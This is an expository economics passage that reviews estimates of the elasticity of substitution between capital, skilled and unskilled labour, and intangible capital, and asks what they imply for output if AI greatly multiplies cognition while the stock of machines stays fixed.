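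A markup on pipe affects both inputs in the same proportion, so it cancels out of the equation for K/L if the economist has measured the cost of machines separately. A mill's power to hold down wages affects only labour, so it does not cancel. The direction of the resulting error varies. One study that Del Río and Rebelo list found σ above 1 for Italy only when it assumed perfect competition, and above 1 for the United States only when it dropped that assumption and also let σ vary. Across the literature, Gechert and colleagues found no systematic difference between studies that assume perfect competition and those that don't.

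### More than two inputs

Once the mill can also buy outside services, such as contract engineering, σ between machines and labour has several definitions, which would agree if there were only two inputs. The Allen elasticity is the response of one input to the price of another, divided by the other input's share of costs. The Morishima elasticity is the response of the ratio of two inputs to the price of one of them, and its value can depend on which price changes. In a study with three or more inputs, "complements" may mean that two inputs have a negative Allen elasticity, which is a far stronger claim than a σ below 1.

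Allen elasticities from a translog function can also be very imprecise when an input is a small part of costs. The formula divides an estimated coefficient by the product of the two cost shares and adds 1. If capital is 10 percent of costs and labour 30 percent, that product is 0.03, so a coefficient of −0.02 ± 0.02 implies an elasticity anywhere from −0.33 to 1.

Ruzic (2023), in *Factor-Biased Outsourcing*, uses a nested CES function to explain a long-standing puzzle. Studies that rely on changes in wages tend to find a higher σ than studies that rely on changes in the cost of capital, with averages of 0.85 and 0.45. In Ruzic's example, labour and outside services form an inner CES mixture with elasticity σ_in, and an outer CES function combines this mixture with capital, with elasticity σ_out. If outside services make up a share s of spending on the mixture, the ratio of capital to labour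 responds to the wage with an elasticity of

s × σ_in + (1 − s) × σ_out

but responds to the cost of capital with an elasticity of σ_out alone (ignoring the sign). When wages rise, the mill can replace its own staff with contractors as well as with machines, so K/L rises further. After adjusting for other differences between studies, Ruzic puts the response to wages at 0.7 to 0.8 and the response to the cost of capital at 0.3 to 0.4. If outside services were half of the mixture, a σ_in of 1.15 and a σ_out of 0.35 would produce this pattern.

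Ruzic (2026), in *The Factor Bias of External Inputs*, extends the argument to raw materials, imports and other inputs from outside the firm, and finds that K/L responds 40 to 80 percent more strongly to the price of labour. Ruzic attributes much of the old disagreement over σ to the omission of these inputs.

For AI, the outer elasticity between cognition and machines corresponds to σ_out, with AI in the place of the contractor. Studies that use the cost of capital are therefore a better match for it than studies that use wages, because the response to wages includes how easily contractors replace staff. An elasticity of 0.3 to 0.4, taken at face value, would leave the leader behind in every row of the table of required elasticities.

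But the figure may be too low. Researchers calculate the cost of using a machine from several assumptions, so it probably contains larger errors than the wage does, and random errors push this kind of estimate towards zero. Ruzic notes that León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman had proposed that unequal measurement error explains the gap between the two kinds of study. Both explanations could be partly right.

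### From one plant to the whole economy

An industry can replace labour with machines even if none of its plants can. In 1955 Hendrik Houthakker modelled the extreme case, in which every plant uses capital and labour in fixed proportions, so σ is zero in each. When wages rise, plants that need a lot of labour produce a smaller share of the industry's output, and the industry uses more capital per worker. If the plants' productivities follow a Pareto distribution, the industry behaves exactly like a Cobb-Douglas function.

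How far σ rises with aggregation depends on how much plants actually differ. Oberfield and Raval derive the formula

σ_agg = (1 − χ)σ + χε

Here σ is the elasticity within a plant, and χ measures how much plants differ in their capital shares, from 0 if all plants have the same share to 1 if some plants use only capital and the rest only labour. The last term, ε, measures how readily buyers switch between plants when the plants' prices change. In the full version of the formula, a plant's use of materials reduces the effect of this switching.

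In American manufacturing, χ is only about 0.1 within industries. In 1987, the elasticity within plants averaged 0.43 and the switching term averaged 2.9, so an industry's elasticity was about 0.9 × 0.43 + 0.1 × 2.9, or 0.68. Shifts between industries raised the elasticity for all manufacturing to 0.72. Oberfield and Raval's estimates across the years they studied range from 0.3 to 0.5 within plants and from 0.5 to 0.7 for manufacturing as a whole.

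By 2007 the aggregate figure had fallen to 0.54, partly because buyers had become less willing to switch and partly because σ within plants had fallen. An earlier version of the paper, Oberfield and Raval (2014), found a stable value of about 0.7 for American manufacturing and a substantially higher value for less-developed countries.

Oberfield and Raval regard their aggregate estimate as an upper limit if plants can open and close, because the comparison between places already includes some of the effect of new plants replacing old ones. Their lower limit, calculated from changes within plants that stay open, averages 0.35, and the corresponding upper limit averages 0.65. If higher wages also lead inventors to develop new kinds of machines, the elasticity could lie anywhere between their estimate and 1.

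The aggregate figure is probably too high for ships or drones. Oberfield and Raval use broad industries, one of which includes ships, aircraft and cars. Some of the substitution in their aggregate comes from buyers switching products, but a navy that needs a frigate cannot buy a car instead. It can move work between shipyards, so σ for its ships may be somewhat higher than for a single yard, but the plant-level figures are a closer guide than the aggregate.

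Some economists object to all aggregate estimates. Del Río and Rebelo acknowledge the Cambridge critique that nobody can measure an economy's total capital independently of how income is divided between wages and profits. Plant-level estimates are less exposed to this problem, though they still require adding up different machines by value.

### What thousands of estimates add up to

The best-known estimate above 1 comes from Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, who in 2014 put σ at 1.25 by comparing how the price of capital had changed in different countries. They argued that cheaper machines had led firms to replace workers, which reduced labour's share of income. This explanation requires σ above 1, because cheaper capital raises labour's share when σ is below 1.

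The estimate of 1.25 is unusual even among studies that use the price of capital, which generally find low values. Comparisons between countries tend to give higher estimates than comparisons between industries, but only by about 0.2, so subtracting that difference would still leave the estimate above 1. Gechert and colleagues cite work by Andrew Glover and Jacob Short that attributes the high figure to more specific biases in the estimation.

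In a 2008 survey of the literature, Robert Chirinko concluded that the elasticity was likely between 0.4 and 0.6. He preferred estimates designed to capture the long run and distrusted comparisons between countries, because countries differ in too many other ways. Two studies of listed companies, a British one from 2008 and an American one from 2011, estimated the elasticity from long-run changes in the cost of capital, and both found 0.4.

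A survey of published estimates of σ will be biased if economists are more likely to publish some results than others. Estimates contain random error, so even if the true value is positive, some careful estimates will be negative or close to zero. A researcher who gets a negative σ will reasonably suspect a mistake and try another specification, but one who gets 1.8 may not notice if it is too high. If researchers discard estimates that are too low and keep those that are too high, the average published estimate rises.

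Gechert and colleagues test for selective reporting by regressing the estimates of σ on their standard errors, which measure how imprecise they are. Without selective reporting, the two should be unrelated, but an extra 0.1 of standard error goes with an extra 0.09 of σ. The regression implies that a perfectly precise estimate would be about 0.5, whereas the average published estimate is 0.9 when every study counts equally.

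They calculate by a different method that researchers are six times more likely to publish a positive estimate than a negative one. Estimates just above the threshold for statistical significance also outnumber those just below it 30 to 9. Most of their other corrections give an elasticity of 0.4 to 0.55, but one that allows the choice of method to affect both the estimate and its precision gives 0.28.

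This correction has a large effect on any model that uses the average. With α at 0.4 and machines fixed, unlimited cognition could raise output about 3,800-fold if σ is 0.9, but only 2.5-fold if σ is 0.5.

Gechert and colleagues' preferred figure is lower still, at 0.3, with an upper limit of 0.6. To get from 0.5 to 0.3, they give more weight to studies that compare industries instead of countries and that use the first-order condition for capital. They also estimate how much each choice of method changes the result when the other features of a study stay the same:

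| Choice of method | Change in σ |
|---|---|
| First-order condition for labour instead of capital | +0.28 |
| Linear approximation instead of the condition for capital | +0.24 |
| Differences between industries instead of countries | −0.19 |
| Normalised production function | −0.28 |
| Explicitly short-run estimate | −0.38 |

The correction from 0.9 to about 0.5 seems well supported, because methods with different assumptions give similar results. Lowering the estimate further to 0.3 is more debatable. That step relies partly on preferring estimates from the condition for capital, which errors in the measured cost of capital would bias downward. Ruzic's explanation doesn't depend on such errors, but it supports the lower figure only for questions about the price of capital. For capital and labour in general, 0.3 to 0.6 is a reasonable range, and the aggregated plant data give good support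 for its upper half.

Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020) find somewhat higher values in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*. They use 2,419 US estimates from 77 studies and put the long-run elasticity for the whole economy at 0.45 to 0.87. Like Gechert and colleagues, they reject Cobb-Douglas. They also find that the elasticity in most industries doesn't differ significantly from that of the whole economy.

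The two meta-analyses disagree about why studies differ. Knoblach and colleagues attribute most of the variation to how studies model technical change, while Gechert and colleagues find that this has little systematic effect. Their samples differ, since Gechert and colleagues include more than 100 countries, but the disagreement is still awkward because the 1978 proof gives good reason to expect assumptions about technology to matter.

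*GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, reduces a borrowed range of this kind to a central value. It averages the exponents ρ that correspond to σ of 0.45 and 0.87 and arrives at −0.65, or a σ of about 0.61. This single value hides most of the uncertainty. With α at 0.4 and fixed machines, unlimited cognition could raise output by a factor of 2.1 at the low end of the range and 460 at the high end. *GATE* also tests exponents from −5 to −0.2, or σ from 0.17 to 0.83, and rules out anything higher so that its labour inputs remain gross complements.

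### Whether the elasticity is changing

Whether σ is stable matters when applying old estimates to a takeoff. Jerbashian (2026), in *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital*, estimates separate elasticities for different types of capital and derives an overall figure, which is below 1 but has been rising. Traditional capital is a gross complement to labour, while information technology and intellectual property together are a gross substitute. An economy that invests more in software and computers may therefore have a higher overall σ without its machine tools becoming any easier to replace.

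*Isoelastic Elasticity of Substitution Production Functions* finds the opposite trend for the United States. It lets σ vary with the ratio of capital to labour, and estimates that σ was 0.8 to 0.9 from 1948 to the 1980s, then went into a long decline. Oberfield and Raval's estimates for manufacturing also fall. Gechert and colleagues find that estimates across the literature rise by about 0.004 a year. They note that at this rate the estimates would take about 175 years to reach the Cobb-Douglas value of 1.

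Feder (2025), in *Disentangling neutral, directional, and complementarity effects of technological change*, lets σ change from year to year in 32 countries between 1994 and 2019. Changes in σ usually contributed modestly to growth, but they contributed more in Canada, South Korea and Britain. The calculation assumes competitive markets, and Feder presents it as a way of accounting for growth and doesn't claim to identify the underlying technology. The calculation still has the problem that Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez found.

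So there is no clear past trend to extend, and AI could change σ itself. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews a model by William Nordhaus in which AI makes capital and labour gross substitutes, after which investment alone can sustain growth. That change would mostly reflect the inner elasticity, which is how well computers replace people. Trammell and Korinek consider a constant σ below 1 a sensible starting point, but note that σ may also depend on which input is more abundant. Estimates from wage gaps of 20 percent are weak evidence about a hundredfold increase in cognition, even if they are accurate for the range they cover.

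### A checklist

Five questions help in judging any estimate of σ, whichever inputs it concerns.

1. Which pair of inputs does it compare? "Labour" may include lifting and welding, and "capital" may include software or buildings. If there are other inputs, the definition of σ matters as well.
2. What made prices or quantities vary, and by how much? A cause unrelated to technology is best. Changes in wages and changes in the cost of capital can give different answers for the same firm.
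3. Does it describe a plant, an industry or an economy? The broader figures include shifts between plants and products, which may not be possible when a country needs one particular product.
4. How long did firms have to adjust? Short-run estimates are usually lower. Some studies isolate the long run on purpose, as *The substitution elasticity, factor shares, long-run growth, and the low-frequency panel model* does by filtering out fast movements in the data.
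5. What does it assume about technology? If the estimate comes from changes over time, look for a version with a different assumption about A and B. If σ moves a lot between versions, the assumption is doing most of the work.

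## Reading the estimates for skilled workers and equipment

Estimates for skilled workers alone leave out much of the manual work included in estimates for all labour. The remaining engineers, planners and managers are a rough proxy for cognition, and the oldest one economists have. In 1969 Zvi Griliches compared American regions with different mixes of workers and found that capital in manufacturing was more complementary to skilled workers than to unskilled ones, a pattern economists call capital–skill complementarity.

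Suppose a computer-controlled saw becomes cheap enough for the pipe mill to buy. The saw replaces several labourers who fed and cut the pipe by hand, but the mill now needs a technician to program it and an engineer to fit it into the line. Cheaper equipment therefore raises the demand for skilled workers relative to other workers.

This could explain a puzzle that Maliar, Maliar and Tsener (2022) describe in *Capital-skill complementarity and inequality*. Between 1963 and 2017, the number of skilled workers in the United States rose from 7.4 million to 56 million, while the number of unskilled workers rose only from 62 million to 94 million. The pay of skilled workers relative to unskilled ones rose by about 0.6 percent a year, even though the much faster growth in their number should have lowered it.

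Griliches's hypothesis is that σ with equipment is lower for skilled workers than for unskilled ones. It would hold if the values were 1.1 and 1.3, even though both groups would then be gross substitutes for equipment. For the two rivals, the level of σ for skilled workers matters more than the difference, because output has a ceiling only if that level is below 1. A study can therefore confirm capital–skill complementarity and still imply no ceiling on output for a country with more AI and fewer machines.

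### The four-input function

The best-known estimates come from Krusell, Ohanian and colleagues (2000), in *Capital‐skill Complementarity and Inequality*. Their production function has four inputs: structures, equipment (E), skilled labour (S) and unskilled labour (U). Leaving out a general productivity term, it combines them in three steps:

Z = [λE^ρ_S + (1 − λ)S^ρ_S]^(1/ρ_S)

X = [μU^ρ_U + (1 − μ)Z^ρ_U]^(1/ρ_U)

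Y = structures^θ × X^(1−θ)

Equipment and skilled labour form a composite input, Z, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between them is 1/(1 − ρ_S). The elasticity between Z and unskilled labour is 1/(1 − ρ_U). Buildings combine with all the other inputs in Cobb-Douglas form, which assumes an elasticity of 1.

The American data cover 1963 to 1992, with workers grouped by education. The price index for equipment adjusts for quality, so a faster computer counts as more equipment. The parameters are estimated by jointly fitting labour's share of income, the ratio of skilled workers' total pay to that of unskilled workers, and the returns on equipment and structures, which should be equal if investors are free to choose between them. The wage premium for skill then follows from the estimated parameters and the data.

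Krusell and colleagues found a σ of 0.67 between equipment and skilled labour, and 1.67 between equipment and unskilled labour. The first estimate looks very precise, with a range of 0.65 to 0.69 at one standard error either way, compared with 1.2 to 2.7 for the second.

That precision depends on an assumption about technology. Skilled workers may have become more productive for reasons unrelated to equipment, such as better schooling or new ways of organising offices. Krusell and colleagues allowed for random changes in the efficiency of each group but no trend, so they had to attribute any lasting rise in the demand for skill to the growth of equipment. This is a version, with more inputs, of the problem that Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez identified.

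A good fit to wages is also only indirect evidence about the level of σ, because in the model the effect of extra equipment on the skill premium is proportional to ρ_U − ρ_S, the difference between the two exponents. Evidence about the level of σ for skilled workers comes more from how well the model fits labour's share of income, and the original estimates later failed to fit that share.

### More recent American data

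Ohanian, Orak and Shen (2021), in *Revisiting Capital-Skill Complementarity, Inequality, and Labor Share*, first ran the model forward to 2019 with its original parameters. The model predicted the skill premium well until the last few years. However, it predicted that labour's share of income would rise from an average of 69 percent to about 78 percent, but the share fell.

The stock of equipment had grown more than eightyfold since 1963, far faster than the supply of skilled workers. With σ at 0.67, skilled workers' share of income should therefore have grown. When Ohanian and colleagues re-estimated the model on all the data, σ rose to 0.76. It was 0.72 when they subtracted depreciation from income, because labour's share of what remains has been fairly stable. They suggest that σ may have risen because technologies such as AI have begun to replace skilled workers, but also point out that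 a higher σ simply fits labour's share better. Even at 0.76, the model's estimate of labour's share is 2 to 4 percentage points too high at the end of the period.

Using data to 2017, Maliar and colleagues also found 0.76 for skilled workers, and 1.71 for unskilled ones. They take the higher estimates as a sign that capital–skill complementarity has become more important. The larger stock of equipment may have increased the effect of complementarity on wages, but the difference between the exponents fell from 0.90 to 0.74, which suggests that the complementarity itself weakened. When they imposed a steeper decline in labour's share, σ for skilled workers rose to 0.79. Ohanian and colleagues object that these estimates imply returns on capital of 35 to 40 percent, which is far too high.

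The two updates agree closely, but they use much the same data and the same assumption about technology, so they are hardly independent confirmation.

The function also shows what these values would mean if only skilled work increased. Suppose labour earns 68 percent of income, equipment 21 percent and structures 11 percent, roughly as in Ohanian and colleagues' estimates, and that skilled and unskilled workers each receive half of labour's share. With the other three inputs fixed, output relative to the base year would be:

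| σ, skilled work and equipment | 10 times the skilled work | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 7.7 |

These ceilings are probably too high for a takeoff. They use the high elasticities for unskilled workers, 1.67 and 1.76, which imply that skilled work and equipment together can easily replace unskilled workers. Firms made that replacement over several decades by buying new equipment, which they cannot do while equipment is fixed. If unskilled workers were as hard to replace as equipment is, the ceilings would be 2.4 and 3.9.

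### Firms, occupations and other countries

In *Capital-skill complementarity in firms and in the aggregate economy*, Berlingieri, Boeri and colleagues (2024) dropped the assumption that only equipment drives the demand for skill. They used records of French firms and looked for price changes caused by events outside the firms. For example, a boom in one industry raises the wages other employers in the region have to pay, and a rise in oil prices makes it more expensive to ship machines from distant countries.

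A later study used the nested function of Krusell and colleagues and estimated a σ of 1.08 between equipment and skilled workers and 1.20 between equipment and unskilled workers, a difference that is not statistically significant. A less restrictive function, which does not require choosing a nesting, gave a small but significant difference. For the French economy as a whole, capital–skill complementarity was about a tenth as strong as Krusell and colleagues' estimates imply. The use of French data does not explain this gap, because the older method gives similar results for France and the United States.

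A σ of 1.08 would remove the ceiling on output. Its margin of error runs from about 0.8 to 1.4, so the estimate is hard to reconcile with 0.67 but consistent with a value somewhat below 1. The main estimate also relies on changes in wages, and Ruzic's work suggests that this method gives higher values when firms can buy services from outside. However, adding the variation in shipping costs gave 1.04 to 1.17, so the reliance on wages probably doesn't fully explain the high estimate.

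Other firm-level studies differ even on the direction of the effect. Berlingieri and colleagues cite one study in which equipment favours neither group and another in which it favours less-skilled workers. Bijnens, Humlum and Vanormelingen (2026) propose in *Integrators* that firms often buy machines without hiring the skilled people those machines require. If an outside contractor programs the pipe mill's new saw, that skilled work doesn't appear on the mill's payroll. Skilled work and machines would then look less complementary in firm data than they are, which would bias estimates of σ upwards.

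Cross-country evidence depends heavily on the data used. In 2004 Duffy, Papageorgiou and Perez-Sebastian found only weak support for capital–skill complementarity in a panel of countries. Some of their tests gave stronger support when they used a lower threshold for counting a worker as skilled. Taniguchi and Yamada (2021), in *ICT Capital-Skill Complementarity and Wage Inequality*, note that those data did not include wages.

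Taniguchi and Yamada used wages and input prices from 14 OECD countries between 1970 and 2005, and let technology follow a different trend in each country. They found a σ of 0.85 between skilled workers and computing and communications equipment, and about 6 between unskilled workers and the same equipment. The first figure stayed between 0.74 and 0.91 in their other tests, so relaxing the assumption about technology does not always raise σ above 1. Their function puts machine tools with buildings in the Cobb-Douglas part, so the σ of 1 for machine tools is an assumption. *The Race between Technology and Woman* (2020) also uses OECD data, but estimates the parameters by sector before combining them. It too finds that computing equipment is more complementary to skilled workers than to unskilled ones.

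Schooling is a crude measure of what people do with machines. Caunedo, Jaume and Keller instead estimated σ for separate occupations in *Occupational Exposure to Capital-Embodied Technical Change* (2023). They used official job descriptions from 1977 and 2015 to list the tools that each of 327 American occupations needs, then used those lists to divide the country's stock of equipment among the occupations. To separate the effect of prices from that of technology, they assumed a steady rate of technical change in each broad occupation. They also used the number of births 16 years earlier as an outside influence on the supply of workers.

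The average σ was 0.81 in high-skill occupations and 1.5 in the others. Technicians had the lowest σ, at 0.65, followed by mechanics and transport workers, at about 0.75, whom most economists would not count as skilled. The estimates for managers and professionals were not clearly different from 1. People who keep machines running seem hard to replace with more machines, whatever their education.

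These figures measure substitution between workers and their own tools. An engineer's equipment is mostly a computer and some instruments, while the welding machine belongs to the welder, so the estimate for engineers can't show whether better engineering could replace a welding machine. In Caunedo and colleagues' model, that depends on how easily the output of one occupation replaces the output of another, an elasticity they estimate at 1.34. Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks, so the two models imply opposite conclusions about a country with plenty of engineering and few machines. The estimate of 1.34 has some basis in data, but nobody observes an occupation's output or prices, so Caunedo and colleagues had to infer both from what employers spent on workers and equipment.

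| Source | Data | σ, skilled | σ, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krusell and colleagues | United States, 1963–1992 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Ohanian and colleagues | United States, 1963–2019 | 0.72 to 0.76 | 1.73 to 1.76 |
| Maliar and colleagues | United States, 1963–2017 | 0.76 | 1.71 |
| Caunedo and colleagues | US occupations, 1984–2015 | 0.81 | 1.5 |
| Taniguchi and Yamada | 14 OECD countries, computing and communications equipment only | 0.85 | 6.3 |
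| Berlingieri and colleagues | French firms, 1990s and 2000s | 1.08 | 1.20 |

The lowest estimates rely on the strongest assumption about technology, so 0.67 should not serve as a central value. A range of 0.7 to 1.1 fits the evidence better for modest changes in the amount of skilled work. This range is higher than the 0.3 to 0.6 that seemed reasonable for capital and labour in general, which is odd if skilled workers are harder to replace with machines than other workers. Differences in method probably explain the gap. Gechert and colleagues corrected the general estimates for selective reporting, but nobody has done the same for the much smaller set of estimates for skilled workers.

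### The reversal around 1890

Capital has not always benefited skilled workers more than unskilled ones. Lafortune, Lewis and Tessada (2019), in *People and Machines*, studied American manufacturing from 1860 to 1930, measuring skill by literacy. They used immigration as a source of changes in the workforce that local factories had not caused. Immigrants tended to settle where earlier arrivals from the same country lived, so a national wave of immigrants from one country changed the share of literate workers in some counties much more than in others.

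Until about 1890, a more literate local workforce led manufacturers to use less capital for each dollar of output. After that, it led them to use more. Capital was thus more complementary to illiterate workers at first and to literate workers later. The change also appears within industries, so it did not come only from the growth of industries that needed more educated workers.

Early factories often used machines and low-skill labour to replace artisans. Later ones ran continuous processes and electric motors, which needed people who could read instructions and look after complicated equipment. *The Origins of Technology-Skill Complementarity* (1998) reports that industries that had more capital per worker and got a larger share of their power from purchased electricity paid their blue-collar workers substantially more between 1909 and 1929. In 1940 those industries also employed more educated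 blue-collar workers.

The reversal had large effects. Lafortune and colleagues calculate that illiterate immigrants arriving after 1897 raised the relative supply of illiterate labour by 35 percent. For manufacturing to absorb them, their relative wages needed to fall by at most 7 percent with the newer technology, but could have needed to fall by as much as 35 percent with the older technology.

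The exact date of the change is uncertain because the data are too noisy to follow it decade by decade. The method shows which group gained more from extra capital, but it doesn't give a σ to compare with 0.67. The result is still good evidence that the relation between skill and machines depends on how factories are designed. AI could change that relation again, in either direction. The earlier change came with new machines and new power sources, which suggests that a factory full of existing equipment would not get the full effect of such a change in the first few years.

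### From skilled workers to AI

Skilled workers and equipment look complementary partly because people need tools. If the pipe mill hires ten engineers, it also buys ten workstations and perhaps a test rig. AI needs chips instead, and a leader in AI may have plenty of them. Leaving out the tools that only human thinkers need would raise σ between cognition and the remaining machines.

Skilled people also design machines. Because the equipment figures adjust for quality, a better design counts as more equipment rather than as thought replacing equipment. Crediting these gains to cognition would give a higher σ, but most new designs help only after someone has built the machine.

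However, many educated workers also use their hands. A surgeon operates, and a site engineer climbs a crane to look for a crack. Part of the measured substitution between skilled workers and equipment therefore comes from physical work, which AI without a body can't do. Removing that part would lower σ.

The equipment figures also include computers, and those of Ohanian and colleagues include intellectual property such as software. Jerbashian found that traditional capital is less substitutable for labour than information technology and intellectual property are, which suggests that σ would be lower for machine tools alone. This is less certain for skilled workers, since Taniguchi and Yamada found that they also complement computing equipment. Caunedo and colleagues' low figures for technicians and mechanics, whose work is closest to the machines, do give some support to a lower σ.

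A bigger problem is that the number of skilled Americans grew only 7.5-fold in 54 years, or less than 4 percent a year, far short of a hundredfold increase. Equipment grew about ten times as much over the same period, so the data mostly show what happens when machines become abundant relative to skilled people, the reverse of a takeoff.

If the equipment figures are right, ten times the cognition with the same machines would only take the ratio of equipment to skilled labour back to about its 1963 level, where the estimates have some support. A hundredfold increase would take it to about a tenth of that level. The tenfold comparison, however, depends on the adjustment for quality. In Taniguchi and Yamada's data, equipment per unit of skilled labour in the United States hardly changed between the 1970s and the 2000s, so by that measure even a tenfold increase in cognition is far outside past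 experience.

A very large increase would probably lower σ, because the pipe mill's planners would run out of easy improvements and approach the physical limits that Growiec and colleagues describe. But cheap cognition also makes it worthwhile to do thinking that no mill would pay an engineer to do, such as watching every weld and continuously adjusting the current. This could keep σ high, or even raise it, over the first tenfold increase.

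Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, add AI to Krusell and colleagues' production function as a separate capital input, rather than as a kind of skilled worker, and estimate how far it replaces or complements the other inputs. This fits the question better, but the data on AI use still cover only a short period and include few cases where AI was plentiful and machines were scarce.

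For a tenfold increase in cognition, some adjustments raise the estimate of σ and others lower it, so there is no strong reason to leave the range of 0.7 to 1.1. For a hundredfold increase, the lower end is more plausible, and σ could well fall below it.

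## Reading the estimates for software and other intangible capital

An engineer's work can leave behind lasting assets, such as a control program, a design or a better way to run a shift. These assets are much harder to measure than hours of work, and the estimates of σ depend heavily on how economists have measured them.

### From spending to a stock

Nobody can count a firm's know-how, and there is hardly any second-hand market for a half-finished scheduling program. Economists therefore start from what firms spend on intangible assets and add it up year by year. If δ is the fraction of the stock that becomes useless each year, the stock in year t is

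stock(t) = (1 − δ) × stock(t − 1) + spending(t)

If the pipe mill spends $100,000 a year on software, its software stock settles at about $333,000 when the depreciation rate δ is 30 percent and at $500,000 when δ is 20 percent. The choice of δ is largely a guess. *Complementarity and Substitutability between Tangible and Intangible Capital* (Hosono, Miyakawa and colleagues, 2016) uses rates of 31.5 percent for software, 15 percent for research and 55 percent for advertising. By comparison, the rate for traditional capital in Jerbashian's data is 3.6 percent.

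Spending figures can also be guesses, because firms write much of their software themselves instead of buying it. Hosono and colleagues estimated a firm's software spending by multiplying its total pay by the share of its staff who worked in information processing, then adding its other information-processing costs.

National accounts also leave out much intangible investment. They count research, software, mineral exploration and artistic works as investment but treat staff training, organisation, design and brands as running costs, according to *Complementarities in capital formation and production* (Thum-Thysen, Voigt and Weiss, 2021). The paper compares countries using a research database that counts both groups as investment.

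Company accounts follow different rules again. In *Intangible Capital and Productivity*, Bontempi and Mairesse (2008) studied Italian manufacturers, which could record applied research, patents and trademarks as assets but had to treat basic research and most advertising as costs. They converted these costs into a capital stock, using a depreciation rate (δ) of 30 percent, and added it to the recorded assets. For firms with research and patents but no brands or advertising, the recorded assets made up 77 percent of the total. Most earlier studies in English had counted only current spending, which would have left these assets out.

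The price of using an intangible asset is the least certain figure of all. National accounts don't report how much income software or research earns, so economists have to calculate this price. *Factor Substitution Possibilities, Labor Share Dynamics, and Inequality* (Velic, 2023) calculates it from government bond yields, depreciation rates and changes in each asset's price, then uses the results to divide up each country's total capital income.

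### How errors in the stock change σ

A wrong value of δ matters mainly when spending changes pace. While spending grows steadily, the estimated stock is wrong by the same proportion every year, so the error cancels out when economists compare growth rates. But if the mill permanently doubles its spending, its estimated stock three years later is 39 percent larger with δ at 15 percent and 91 percent larger with δ at 55 percent. Suppose the true rate is 15 percent, the mill spent more because software prices fell, and the economist knows those prices from another source. Using 55 percent would then nearly double the estimate of σ.

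Usually the economist has no other source for the price of use, and calculates it by dividing an asset's income by its stock. If the stock is 10 percent too high, the price is then about 10 percent too low. That looks exactly like a firm with σ = 1, which buys 10 percent more when the price falls by 10 percent. Let V be the variance of the true changes in relative price and N the variance of random errors in the stock, both in logarithms. A simple regression of quantities on prices then gives

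estimated σ = (σV + N)/(V + N)

If V and N are equal, the estimate falls halfway between the true σ and 1, so a true σ of 0.3 appears as 0.65 and a true σ of 1.6 appears as 1.3. An estimate close to 1 is therefore weaker evidence that the true σ is close to 1 for intangibles than for machines, whose stocks contain smaller errors. Economists often try to avoid this bias by using earlier years' values to predict current ones, but that works only if the errors don't persist, and an error from the wrong depreciation rate can persist for years.

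### Intangible capital against physical capital

Velic's estimates cover 25 advanced economies, mostly from 1995 to 2015. The production function has four inputs: intangible capital, tangible capital (equipment and structures), skilled labour (workers with degrees) and all other workers. Like Krusell and colleagues' function, it combines them in steps, so the result depends on which pair comes first. Velic tried two orders:

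| Combined first | σ within that pair | Added next | σ between it and the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangible capital and skilled labour | 1.16 | Intangible capital | 0.06 |
| Intangible capital and skilled labour | 0.29 | Tangible capital | 1.27 |

The estimates of 0.06 and 1.27 conflict less than they seem to, although the first alone would suggest that knowledge is almost useless without more machines, and the second that it can replace them without limit. With Velic's average income shares and all other inputs fixed, unlimited intangible capital would raise output by less than 1 percent in the first version and by 2.6 percent in the second. In both, software adds little to output without more skilled people to use it.

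If skilled labour and intangible capital both rise tenfold, output doubles in the first version and rises by a factor of 2.2 in the second. If both rise a hundredfold, output rises by factors of 5.0 and 6.3. AI that can both write software and do the work of the people who use it would be like an increase in both inputs, so the 1.27 estimate is more relevant to a leader with better AI. That estimate implies no ceiling on output.

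There are two reasons not to rely on Velic's estimate for factories. First, its measure of tangible capital includes houses, shops and offices. Second, Velic illustrates the substitution with online services that replace bank branches and shops. A bank can close a branch because customers only needed information from it, but a mill still needs its welding line to join metal.

The other reason is that the estimates imply changes in technology that are hard to believe. In the first version, skilled workers become 9.8 percent more efficient every year, or about seven times as efficient over two decades, while tangible capital loses 4.7 percent of its efficiency a year. In the second version, the gain is 4.8 percent and the loss is 2.2 percent, which is less extreme but still implausible. As with Del Río and Rebelo's estimates, an error in these trends would affect σ.

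Bontempi and Mairesse's data are closer to the pipe mill, covering 14,254 manufacturing firms between 1982 and 1999. They combined the two kinds of capital in three ways: as a product, which fixes σ at 1; as a weighted sum, which makes σ infinite; and as a CES function, whose σ is estimated from the data. (In their conclusion, they say the weighted sum has an elasticity of zero, but a sum means perfect substitutes.) The CES estimates of σ run from 1.1 to infinity, or from 1.1 to 1.7 in the versions they consider least biased, which set labour's weight equal to its typical share of value added.

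The three forms fit the data almost equally well, so these results are weaker evidence for σ above 1 than they appear. In the version based on five-year growth rates, the measure of unexplained variation was 0.362 for the product, 0.364 for the sum and 0.361 for the CES function. The median firm's intangible capital was only 3.8 percent of its tangible capital, so even a large change in intangible capital had little effect on output.

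The method probably also biases σ upward. A firm with almost no recorded intangibles can still make good pipe. The product form predicts that such a firm will produce noticeably less, whereas the sum does not, so the sum fits better. But the firm may have know-how that never entered its accounts, in which case the high σ results from the missing records. In addition, brands and advertising made up 63 percent of the intangible capital in the sample, and neither can replace a machine.

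The choice of σ has little effect on what the Italian estimates imply. For the median firm, with labour and machines fixed, a hundredfold increase in intangible capital would raise output by 34 percent with σ at 1, by 57 percent with σ at 1.7 and by 58 percent with σ infinite. The small weight on intangible capital limits the gain in all three cases. This weight is a poor guide to AI, because staff do most of a firm's thinking, and their work counts as labour.

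### What an interaction term can show

Hosono et al. and Thum-Thysen et al. estimated an interaction coefficient, c, rather than σ itself. They added the term c × log(tangible capital) × log(intangible capital) to a Cobb-Douglas function in logarithms. A positive c means that each kind of capital is more productive when a firm has more of the other.

The sign of c shows on which side of 1 σ lies. Let e be the percentage by which output rises when both kinds of capital rise by one percent. With labour and output held constant, it follows that

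σ = e/(e + 2c)

If e is 0.3, for example, σ is 0.77 when c is 0.045 and 1.36 when c is −0.04.

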